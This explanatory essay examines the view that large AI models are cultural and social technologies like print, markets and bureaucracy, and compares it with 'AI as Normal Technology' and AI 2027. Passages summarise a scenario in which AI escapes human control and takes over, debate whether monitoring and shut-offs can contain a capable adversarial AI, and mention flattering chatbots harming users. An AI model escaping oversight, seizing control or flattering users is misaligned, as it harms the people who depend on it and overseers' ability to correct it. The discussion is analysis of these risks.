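# AI as a Cultural and Social Technology: What the Framing Implies for AI Risk, and How It Has Been Received

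## What does it mean to call AI a cultural and social technology?

Large models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on vast collections of human writing, pictures and other media. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), a four-page article published in *Science* in March 2025, argues that these models are a new means for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that they belong in a family with print, markets and bureaucracies. It also argues that public debate about large models starts from a mistake. That debate mostly concerns whether they are turning into intelligent, autonomous agents, perhaps with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the ability to match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual work.

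The four authors came from different fields. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, studies how children learn, and the comparison of AI with writing and libraries was originally hers. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, added markets and bureaucracies to the comparison. James Evans, a sociologist at Chicago, studies how AI can expose parts of human culture that nobody could survey before, and this interest is behind the article's more hopeful passages. The four disclosed that Evans took up a visiting position at Google after they had submitted the article. Farrell (2025) described roughly this division of labour five months later in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*

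### How a large model is made

Developers first train a large language model (LLM) to predict the next word in text from the internet and books. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After billions of these adjustments, the developers have a statistical model of how people write.

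Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, his longer commentary on the article, gives the technical version: an LLM is a probability model of sequences of symbols, fitted by maximum likelihood. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each one given the words before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

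Training adjusts the model's settings to make the collected text as probable as possible. The logarithm of this probability is a "proper" score, meaning a forecaster does best on average by reporting the actual frequencies. Training therefore pushes the model towards writing what people write, whether or not it is true.

A user's prompt is the opening of a sequence, and the model draws a continuation according to the probabilities of what could come next. Most prompts do not exactly match anything in the collected text. The model can still respond sensibly because training also determines which contexts count as similar, a technique that statisticians call smoothing. But smoothing also removes differences that the model treats as unimportant.

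In a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they liked more probable. Farrell and colleagues say that tens of thousands of people do this work. RLHF makes it harder to describe a model as a summary of existing text because, as Shalizi concedes in a note, it aims to some extent at a different distribution from the one in the training text. But it also supports Farrell and colleagues' main point, that a great deal of human judgement has gone into the model.

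They give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. This person, they say, is really dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the RLHF workers. Shalizi adds the writers of job-hunting handbooks and, for a user who wants a scrap of code, the people who used to post on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow.

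Part of this claim is measurable. Researchers can use a method called influence functions to estimate how much an output would change if a given document had counted for more in training. Farrell and Shalizi returned to the point in *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), where they write that anyone with the right access to a model and its training text can trace an output back to individual sources and their authors. Such tracing shows that the output depends on those sources. It is more debatable whether this dependence is a social relation, since the earlier letter writers never learn of it. Farrell and Shalizi reply that such indirect relations are common in modern life, and their standard example is the market.

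### Cultural, social and lossy

A cultural technology changes how people pass on what they know, as writing, print and the library catalogue did. A social technology coordinates many people by processing information about them, as a market, a bureaucracy or an election does. "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies" puts large models in both categories. Like a catalogue, a model gives people access to what others have recorded, but it can also rework that material. A user can have it condense ornate prose into plain language or turn a simple argument into flowery metaphor. The paper likens this reworking of information at scale to what markets and states do.

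Shalizi accepts that all technology is cultural in the sense that people learn to make and use tools from one another, but proposes a narrower test. A specifically cultural technology changes the process of cultural transmission itself, as writing, printing and sound recording do. Steam power does not qualify, however much it changed society. Farrell and colleagues make the same distinction in *Science*. They add that a cultural technology can matter little, and suggest that Wikipedia's effects may have been limited.

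Shalizi's test works well for sorting technologies, but it doesn't show whether something is an agent. A schoolteacher, who is an agent, also changes how knowledge passes between generations. So even if large models pass the test easily, the claim that they are not agents still needs a separate argument.

Chatbots and markets both depend on summaries. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, gives the example of car batteries. Battery makers do not need to understand lithium mining, because the price of lithium gives them the information they need. The idea comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices condense knowledge no single mind could hold. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries "lossy", by which they mean incomplete, selective and impossible to invert. Nobody can work back from a price to the strikes, ore grades and shipping delays behind it. An election result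 is also lossy, because it records how many people chose each candidate but not why they did or how strongly they felt.

A trained model preserves patterns of wording but loses much of the detail in its training documents. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared LLMs to blurry JPEGs, images that have lost fine detail because they were compressed to save space. When a user asks for a lost detail, the model may fill the gap with a plausible invention. Farrell accepts the comparison but denies that it sets LLMs apart, since prices, bureaucratic categories and opinion polls arguably lose as much detail or more.

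Farrell and Shalizi later adopted a term from complexity science, "coarse-graining", for any simplified representation of something complex. Such summaries discard information, and some people are better placed than others to profit from what is missing. The Knight Institute essay illustrates this with nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. Honest traders all gained from this. But the owners of the grain elevators could mix just enough good grain into a poor lot to lift it into a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the grain. The farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the scheme looked like a technical matter.

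The analogy is imperfect, and Farrell and Shalizi have noted some of the differences themselves. *On Shoggothim* (2023), a post on Shalizi's blog Three-Toed Sloth, points out that markets and states operate through people, while an LLM takes in what people have produced. Timing also differs, because training is so expensive that developers update the largest models only at long intervals. The price of lithium can change the day a mine closes, but a finished model has no information about the closure until somebody supplies it.

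### Agents, and what the authors concede

Farrell and colleagues describe intelligent agents as able, like humans and other animals, to perceive and act on a changing external world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. Software companies use "agent" more loosely, for any system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, which a program could do without forming a goal of its own. Some disagreement over whether AI systems are agents arises because people use the word in these two ways.

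The article argues that large models fall short of the standard because they only sample and generate text and images. In its account, they "hallucinate", stating falsehoods as fluently as facts, because they have no conception of truth and falsity, though it grants that engineers can reduce the problem. People see agents in them anyway, out of a habit formed by stories, and the article calls chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit".

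Many people in the industry expected that "scaling", or giving current designs more data and computing power, would soon lead to AGI agents. Farrell and colleagues' boldest claim is that large models differ fundamentally from agents and that scaling will not change this. The article contains little argument for the claim beyond its remarks on hallucination. Most of the support is elsewhere, in Gopnik's experiments comparing models with children and in Shalizi's case that a model prompted to act as an agent still has no goals. The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because it does not cover changes to the design or training method.

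They concede that some AI systems, in robotics for example, do try to find things out about the world as agents do, and they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day succeed, since "Human brains do, after all." They judged in 2025 that all such systems were far from human capacities, and they wanted to keep any debate about future agents separate from the study of current large models. Their denial of agency is thus partly a judgement about the technology of the time, and later systems could overturn it. In their later Knight Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making, but they add that even something close to AGI would produce lossy summaries, so questions about what gets lost, and who gains by it, would remain.

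The authors write that thinking of large models as cultural technologies "increases rather than decreases their potential impact". Advances in print helped to bring on the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and markets and bureaucracies were central to the upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The authors say they do not know whether large models will matter as much, but they expect the effects to differ from those of steam and electricity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, by contrast, take electricity as a model in "AI as normal technology". Because the authors compare AI to print, markets and bureaucracies, they focus more on uniform knowledge, disrupted institutions and concentrated power than on machine takeover.

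### Where the idea came from

Gopnik made this argument before ChatGPT existed. In a July 2022 *Wall Street Journal* essay, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2023), Gopnik wrote of the language models of the day that "intelligence and agency are the wrong categories for understanding them". On this view, asking whether such a model is intelligent is like asking whether the University of California's library is intelligent. Gopnik repeated the comparison late that year in *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, a column for the Association for Psychological Science, and added that writing and print had worked only because people also invented editors, librarians and libel laws.

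Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) gave the first academic account of the idea in *Imitation versus Innovation*. They argue that culture advances through a balance of imitation, which passes on existing knowledge, and innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. They describe large models as extremely good engines of imitation. Shalizi calls this position "Gopnikism", a word he thinks he coined in late 2022 or early 2023, and Farrell adopted the term in his newsletter, *Programmable Mutter*.

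The social half of the argument reached a wide public through *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023), an essay in *The Economist* that started from a meme then popular among people who worked on AI. Shoggoths, in H. P. Lovecraft's horror novel *At the Mountains of Madness*, are shapeless artificial servants that rebel against their creators. The meme shows one hiding behind a human mask and a smiley face, which represent the friendly chatbot covering something alien. Farrell and Shalizi agreed that LLMs are shoggoths, and said that people had lived among shoggoths for centuries in the form of the market system, bureaucracy and electoral democracy, which are all vast, impersonal systems that condense more human knowledge than anyone could grasp.

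Seth, a reader commenting on *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a Language Log post about the essay, thought the essay missed what people worried about AI fear. They have in mind an AI that, unlike a market, would still exist if humanity did not. The objection is fair, and the comparison with markets does not answer it. Only the claim that large models are not agents could answer it.

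Both halves of the framing draw on Herbert Simon, who helped to found AI research and had trained as a political scientist. In 1956 he and Allen Newell called their subject "complex information processing", and Shalizi believes fewer myths would have grown up around the field if that duller name had stuck. Throughout his career, Simon argued that people have limited powers of calculation in a complicated world and build institutions to compensate. He saw no sharp boundary between such institutions and computers. In January 1956, while their computer was still on back order, Simon and Newell first ran their theorem-proving program on people. They gathered Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students in a university building and gave each a card with one component of the program, and the group proved the theorems by carrying out the steps by hand.

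Shalizi has kept refining the view. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, a talk given in March, Shalizi (2026) argues that generative AI works by formula, that much of human culture does too, and that formulas are traditions, so generative AI is mechanized tradition. He does not mean this as an insult, since formulas can be useful. In his 2025 commentary, he gives the example of the scientific paper, whose rigid layout is a formula that lets readers quickly find out which reagents the chemists used.

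## Which AI risks does the framing put first, and how strong is the evidence?

If generative AI is mechanized tradition, as Shalizi argues, one risk is that everybody ends up drawing on the same traditions. In their *Science* article, Farrell and colleagues warn of this homogenization, which would narrow the range of ideas, styles or topics that people produce. They also warn that large models may disrupt existing institutions, and that the companies that own the models may gain power over the people who produce information. They think talk of AGI distracts from these risks.

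Researchers have measured homogenization several times but disagree about what the measurements show. The argument about institutions relies mainly on history and the logic of optimization. The struggle between producers of information and AI companies has already reached regulators.

### Why a model might narrow culture

The *Science* article leaves open whether large models will make culture more uniform or more fragmented. People once disagreed in the same way about markets and bureaucracies. The sociologist Max Weber feared that they would make life deadeningly uniform, while John Stuart Mill thought that trade would expose people to other ways of living. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models could make culture more uniform because developers fit them to do well on average.

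Training reduces a model's average error over all its text, and a subject that makes up 1% of the text counts for only 1% of that average. Suppose an adjustment lowers the error on common subjects by one point but raises it on the rare subject by fifty. The average error still falls by about half a point (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49), so training tends to produce the adjustment. A larger model has more capacity to learn both, but Farrell and Shalizi write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that all statistical models face some trade-off of this kind. They add that a model may give no sign that it is dealing with unfamiliar material.

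Poor accuracy on rare subjects is not the same thing as narrowness, though. Here is a toy example with invented numbers. In a collection of texts about some question, 70% take view A, 20% take view B and 10% take view C. A model that samples faithfully will reproduce that split over many answers. But developers, and some users, can change the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours likely outputs. If p is a view's original share and T is the temperature, then

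new share = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all three views)

At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the shares become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.54, gives about 91%, 7% and 2%.

| Sampling method | View A | View B | View C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (faithful) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| Always the likeliest view | 100% | 0% | 0% |

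Real models apply the temperature to each next word, not to whole views, so the effect is less tidy. Still, the same trained model can preserve minority views, nearly erase them or exaggerate them, depending on the temperature. If the people who rate answers during RLHF tend to prefer view A, the model may give view A almost every time, even at temperature 1. The prompt also matters, since a user who asks for a single answer will probably see only view A but may see all three views after asking for the main positions.

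### What the studies of homogenization found

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how similar chatbots' answers are. The researchers put 100 open-ended requests, drawn from real conversations, to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to score how similar the answers were, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave identical mottos.

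The main test used a temperature of 1, so a low temperature cannot explain the repetition. The test did exclude the least likely words at each step, which makes rare answers less likely. But when Jiang and colleagues switched to a sampling method meant to increase variety, at a temperature of 2, 61% of pairs still scored above 0.8.

A score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be, and the study collected no human answers to the same requests. It used answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.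 They found that 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. The team tried to collect human answers to check this, but left them out because it suspected that chatbots had written most of them. Asking the models for startling imagery, or for something other than the obvious metaphor, cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the team could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

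*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Evans co-authored and *Nature* accepted, is the largest study of narrowing in science. The researchers searched 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received almost five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, measured by how widely a sample of papers spreads across a map of topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues suspect that AI draws scientists towards subjects with plentiful data.

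This is weaker support for the framing than it first appears. Most of the AI was older machine learning, such as image classifiers, not large models trained on human culture. Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. AI papers also made up only 0.75% of the total, so their narrower spread is little evidence about the range of science as a whole.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, examined whole fields, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They measured how much randomly paired papers overlapped in their words and technical terms. In physics and mathematics, papers were as varied after 2022 as before. Computer science papers became less varied, but at a nearly constant rate since 2015. Biomedical papers seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but much of this effect disappeared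 when the team removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and contributors' roles. Both studies could be right, because papers that use AI can resemble one another while the field as a whole stays varied.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested large models more directly. They combined five systems for generating research ideas with five language models and collected 219,655 proposals across 12 fields. Each proposal started from five published papers, and the prompts asked for novel ideas. Within a research area, the proposals were still 7.5% less spread out than the human papers, and they stayed closer to their starting papers than later human research did. Some of this gap may come from the test's design, since a proposal that blends five papers will tend to lie between them.

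More capable AI might have a different effect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes theoretical work by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI of limited or moderate capability draws scientists towards incremental research, and only very capable AI leads them to more novel questions. Tang and Yang's results show no sign of this shift yet. Of the five models they tested, GPT-5.4, the only proprietary one, produced the narrowest set of ideas, though a single model is weak evidence.

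Farrell and colleagues hope that developers could design large models to increase diversity. They suggest building "society-like" groups of models that have different perspectives and debate one another, or using models to find gaps between areas of human expertise. If Jiang and colleagues are right that models from different companies give similar answers, combining those models will not be enough. Developers would have to build in the differences, and the experiments with prompts suggest they can, at least in part.

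### Can AI replace bureaucracy?

Poor performance on rare cases would also be a problem in government, where officials often deal with people in unusual circumstances. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) nevertheless expect AGI to be able to take over most administrative decisions. They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. Like Farrell and Shalizi, they start from Simon's view of human limits, and they think AGI could overcome those limits in two ways. A government agency could become a "single, vast, AGI system" that runs copies of itself to do many tasks at once. Or it could keep its offices and ranks but fill them with AI agents, which would apply the rules faster and more predictably than people.

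They also expect capable AI to handle unusual cases better than existing software. Their example is the software the US tax agency uses to audit people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners. It follows fixed rules and can process only simple tax returns like those of the claimants, which is partly why they are audited at a high rate, with Black single mothers disproportionately affected. A more capable system could consider context and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

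Farrell and Shalizi reply that this picture misunderstands what officials do. In the Knight Institute essay they take an example from Simon and two colleagues. During the Depression, the Work Projects Administration had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed, and these goals often called for different policies. A computer can find the best policy only if somebody first combines the goals into a single score, such as

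score = w × stimulus + (1 − w) × immediate help

Once somebody has chosen w, the computer can search for the policy with the highest score. But no calculation can determine what w should be, because the two goals have no common measure. Officials at every level face choices like this and often revise their goals as they go. Farrell and Shalizi also draw on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that much of the coordination in government comes from officials adjusting to one another rather than from orders at the top.

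This argument shows that AI would not take the politics out of administration, but not that people would always make the choices better. Human officials have no formula for w either, and a model trained on records of their decisions might make comparable judgements. Farrell and Shalizi answer that nobody has a general way to measure how well a model balances such goals, let alone to improve it. The same is true of people, but the public can hold an official responsible for a bad decision. Bullock and colleagues concede that nobody can punish an AI system in the sense that they can punish an official. Their case also depends heavily on defining the system as one that matches skilled adults at nearly everything, since such a system would be good at administration too.

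The two sides agree more about the dangers. Bullock and colleagues worry that cheap monitoring would let governments punish every minor offence, and that a few people could control the whole administration. They also see the opposite danger, that private groups with powerful AI could leave governments too weak to govern.

Farrell and Shalizi doubt that rulers would gain such complete control, because AI would give them more summaries that leave out information. Chinese leaders, for example, have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If leaders relied on reports from an LLM, officials could write their documents to influence those reports. Bad summaries contributed to famine in Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central government took the crops, and more than 30 million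 people starved.

The essay also describes benefits. LLMs could translate between the jargons of the US armed services, which cause enough confusion that the Department of Defense has an office to deal with it. They could also bring together information scattered across an agency's files. But they are better at finding common themes in public comments than at noticing the one comment that raises a new problem. The essay supports this last claim with work published in 2019 and 2024, so the claim may understate what newer models can do.

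Beliefs about AGI may already have affected institutions. Farrell and Shalizi say such beliefs helped inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal administration. Someone close to the project told one of them that losing expert staff would not harm national security, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. This is only one conversation, and they accept that the cuts had many causes.

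Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that a bureaucracy run with LLMs will be harder to control than either its critics or its supporters expect. Nobody can easily tell which details an LLM ignores, so leaders will struggle to steer it precisely or to make up for what it misses. The people it harms will struggle too, because, like the Chicago grain farmers, they may know that something is wrong without being able to say what. The bet is plausible, but governments have not used LLMs in this way for long enough to test it.

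### Who profits from information?

Farrell and colleagues say that every new cultural technology creates conflict between the people who produce information and those who distribute it. Writers and publishers, for example, need each other, but each would like to get the other's services cheaply. Digital copying had already made this conflict worse, as the troubles of local newspapers show. Large models could worsen it further because they can process all the available information at once and because a few companies own them. A company can profit from reporters' work by using it to answer questions, even if readers never visit the newspaper.

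A dispute over Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results, is a current example. Google launched them in France on 22 July 2026, and by mid-August a French press association had asked the national competition authority to make Google pay publishers for them (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). Meanwhile, the European Commission was asking publishers whether they planned to use a new opt-out from Google's AI search features and what commercial considerations affected their choice (The News International, 2026, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*). Opting out helps publishers only if they don't lose too many readers by doing so.

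In October five French publisher groups complained to the EU about Google's AI Overviews. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, reported that they were adding evidence from the French launch to an existing investigation, in which fines can reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue. The complaints show that the conflict is real, but they do not establish how much income publishers have lost. Google's power over publishers also does not come entirely from large models, since newspapers depended on its search engine long before it added AI summaries.

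Farrell and colleagues propose building countervailing institutions, meaning rules and organizations that limit the harm a technology does. Print eventually had peer review, in addition to the editors and libel laws Gopnik had already mentioned, and markets had deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission. They stress that these institutions worked unevenly, needed constant revision and came about only through sustained effort. Competition regulators are playing this role in the dispute with Google.

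Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, describe how people outside government can take part. In the United States, a proposed algorithm for allocating kidneys to transplant patients set off a debate because the weight it gave to factors such as age and medical history could decide who lived. Doctors and scientists dominated at first, but patients and donors' families won a place in the debate. After about ten years, the participants reached a compromise that most of them could accept. Such a campaign would be harder to run against a large model, because it contains no short list of weights to argue about.

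## How does the framing differ from "AI as normal technology", and what do AI safety writers reply?

Countervailing institutions take time to build, and writers on AI disagree about how much time there will be. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that AI will change the economy about as gradually as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

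### The normal technology view and AI 2027

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and the slower process by which people and organizations change their habits to use those products. Electricity went through the same stages. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis.

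In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. But they distinguish capability from power, and think organizations can limit the power of even a very capable system by restricting its access, monitoring it and building in automatic shut-offs. They also expect organizations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. So they call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts disastrously against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk.

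By contrast, in AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published the same month, AI companies use AI to speed up AI research, and the resulting feedback loop produces superhuman systems within a few years. These systems begin to escape human control while the United States and China race each other, and in the worse ending, AI takes over.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made some concessions on AI self-improvement. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, but acknowledged that this would make it more likely that they were wrong. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses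 to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization that will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. They still expect human and organizational change to set the pace.

The framing leads to similar doubts about a sudden takeover, but it asks different questions.

| | Normal technology view | The framing |
|---|---|---|
| Historical analogy | Electricity, the internet | Markets, bureaucracy, print |
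| Reason for slow change | Products, workflows and safety testing take time | People fight over how to reorganize society, and who gains |
| Main risks | Inequality, concentrated power, surveillance, misuse | Uniform knowledge, disrupted institutions, concentrated power |
| Remedy | Resilience: many defences spread across society | Countervailing institutions, and a social science of AI |
| Willingness to predict | Some testable forecasts, but no distant scenarios | Very little |

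### Farrell's Slow Singularity

In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Programmable Mutter, September 2025), Farrell argues that the debate between AI 2027 and "AI as normal technology" leaves out most of what will happen to society. He thinks anyone who believes AI 2027 will see social upheaval as trivial compared with whether humanity survives. Narayanan and Kapoor do expect upheaval, but he says that, as computer scientists, they have few specific arguments about what form it will take.

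Farrell's alternative borrows the term "Singularity" from the other camp. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman machines would soon cause a Singularity, a sudden break after which the old rules of history would no longer hold. Shalizi replied in 2010 that the Singularity had already happened and was the industrial revolution. He argued that technology had grown in ways nobody could forecast, daily life had changed beyond recognition, and vast impersonal systems for processing information had spread across the world. Shalizi thought this was over by 1918. Farrell drops the end date and argues that people are still living through a "Slow Singularity", of which mechanization, electrification, computers and now AI are successive stages.

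Farrell's account of delay is more political than Narayanan and Kapoor's. A factory owner who installs electric motors has to solve an engineering problem, but also has to agree with the workers on who will do what and for how much. This does not show that AI 2027 is wrong, because a future transformation could be fast even if past ones were slow. Farrell mostly sets that possibility aside.

Narayanan and Kapoor say so little about social effects because they think nobody can predict them. In their guide, they note that the harm some people have suffered from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had forecast did not happen. Farrell hopes social scientists can do better but admits they are nowhere near ready.

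### Is AI moving quickly or slowly?

Adoption figures from late 2026 support both camps because they measure different things. According to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a quarter of US businesses use AI, and use is rising gradually. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's November report, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, writes that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

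The best evidence for AI 2027 is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic*, published in November 2026. METR is an independent evaluator that had access to internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

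Doubling the speed of research is a large change, but the AI 2027 scenario requires the speed to keep rising. Three years at twice the old pace would produce six years' worth of progress, while a pace that doubled again each year would produce 14 years' worth (2 + 4 + 8). METR's estimate cannot show which will happen. It also concerns well-specified tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between those and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers.

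So the evidence on adoption favors the normal technology view, and the evidence on research has strengthened the case for AI 2027. The adoption figures would count heavily against AI 2027 only if its scenario depended on ordinary businesses adopting AI, and its authors say it does not.

### What safety writers reply

Safety writers have mostly replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, and seem to have written no comparably substantial reply to the *Science* article. Farrell's September essay answers one direct critic, William Cullerne Bown, on a point unrelated to rogue AI. Bown accepts that LLMs are a cultural technology but denies that they are a social one, because a market produces a single number and an LLM does not. Farrell replies that bureaucratic categories also serve many purposes.

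Some of the safety replies still apply to the framing, because both views assume that people and institutions will go on directing what AI does. Farrell and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that large models are not agents, while Narayanan and Kapoor say that institutions can contain very capable systems. Evidence that AI systems were pursuing goals of their own would therefore weaken the framing more directly than it would weaken "AI as normal technology".

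Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, blogger and co-author of AI 2027, wrote the fullest reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but he cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The users who matter most in AI 2027 are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and little prevents an AI company from using its own latest model.

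This is a good objection to the claim that adoption will be slow, but it barely weakens the framing. If millions of professionals privately consult the same few models, the narrowing of ideas that Farrell and colleagues worry about could begin before any institution decides to adopt them.

Alexander also doubts that control will be enough. He agrees that monitoring and restricted access will help while AI is roughly as capable as people, but he thinks they would work against a far more capable adversary about as well as a good password works against a national spy agency. Spy agencies secure their computers but also worry about whether their own staff are loyal. The equivalent for AI is alignment, which means training systems to pursue what people want. The comparison works only if AI becomes an adversary with aims of its own, and Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are like this.

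The two sides also disagree about what to do when nobody knows whether a danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. Alexander replies that uncertainty doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. To take invented numbers, someone who sees a 10% chance that dangerous misalignment is possible, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is, should estimate a 2% risk of catastrophe (0.10 × 0.20). He recalls that in early 2020 many people dismissed a pandemic as too speculative to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such probabilities have no sound basis because there is no record of similar events. They still want policymakers to fund research that reduces the uncertainty and to build defences that would help whether or not the danger is real.

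They declined to answer Alexander point by point, saying he had mostly talked past them. He treats self-improvement as the central question, but they think the main limits on AI come from organizations, laws and the need for real-world testing, which would still constrain a better-designed model.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay by the blogger oliviahelens, covers much of the same ground and adds a sharper logical objection. It argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, and is weak evidence about the technology they are adopting. It also criticizes the claim that AI is not more intelligent than people who use AI, which is close to true by definition because any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. Chess players once said that a human with a computer would always beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 adding a human no longer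 helped.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. oliviahelens thinks both predictions are already failing, and cites a study in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in one-on-one debates. But changing someone's opinion in a debate is easier than getting them to act against their own interests, so the persuasion prediction is still open.

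### What the two camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three AI 2027 authors published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything else they can, faster and more cheaply. The two sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They disagree about whether a company could build it without years of real-world feedback.

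Eli Lifland and his coauthors had never been certain of the date in their scenario, AI 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he said they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. By the time of the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Thomas Larsen's was 2033.

Both camps also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that current AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that companies should be open about their safety measures. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast now looks wrong, because within about a year an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

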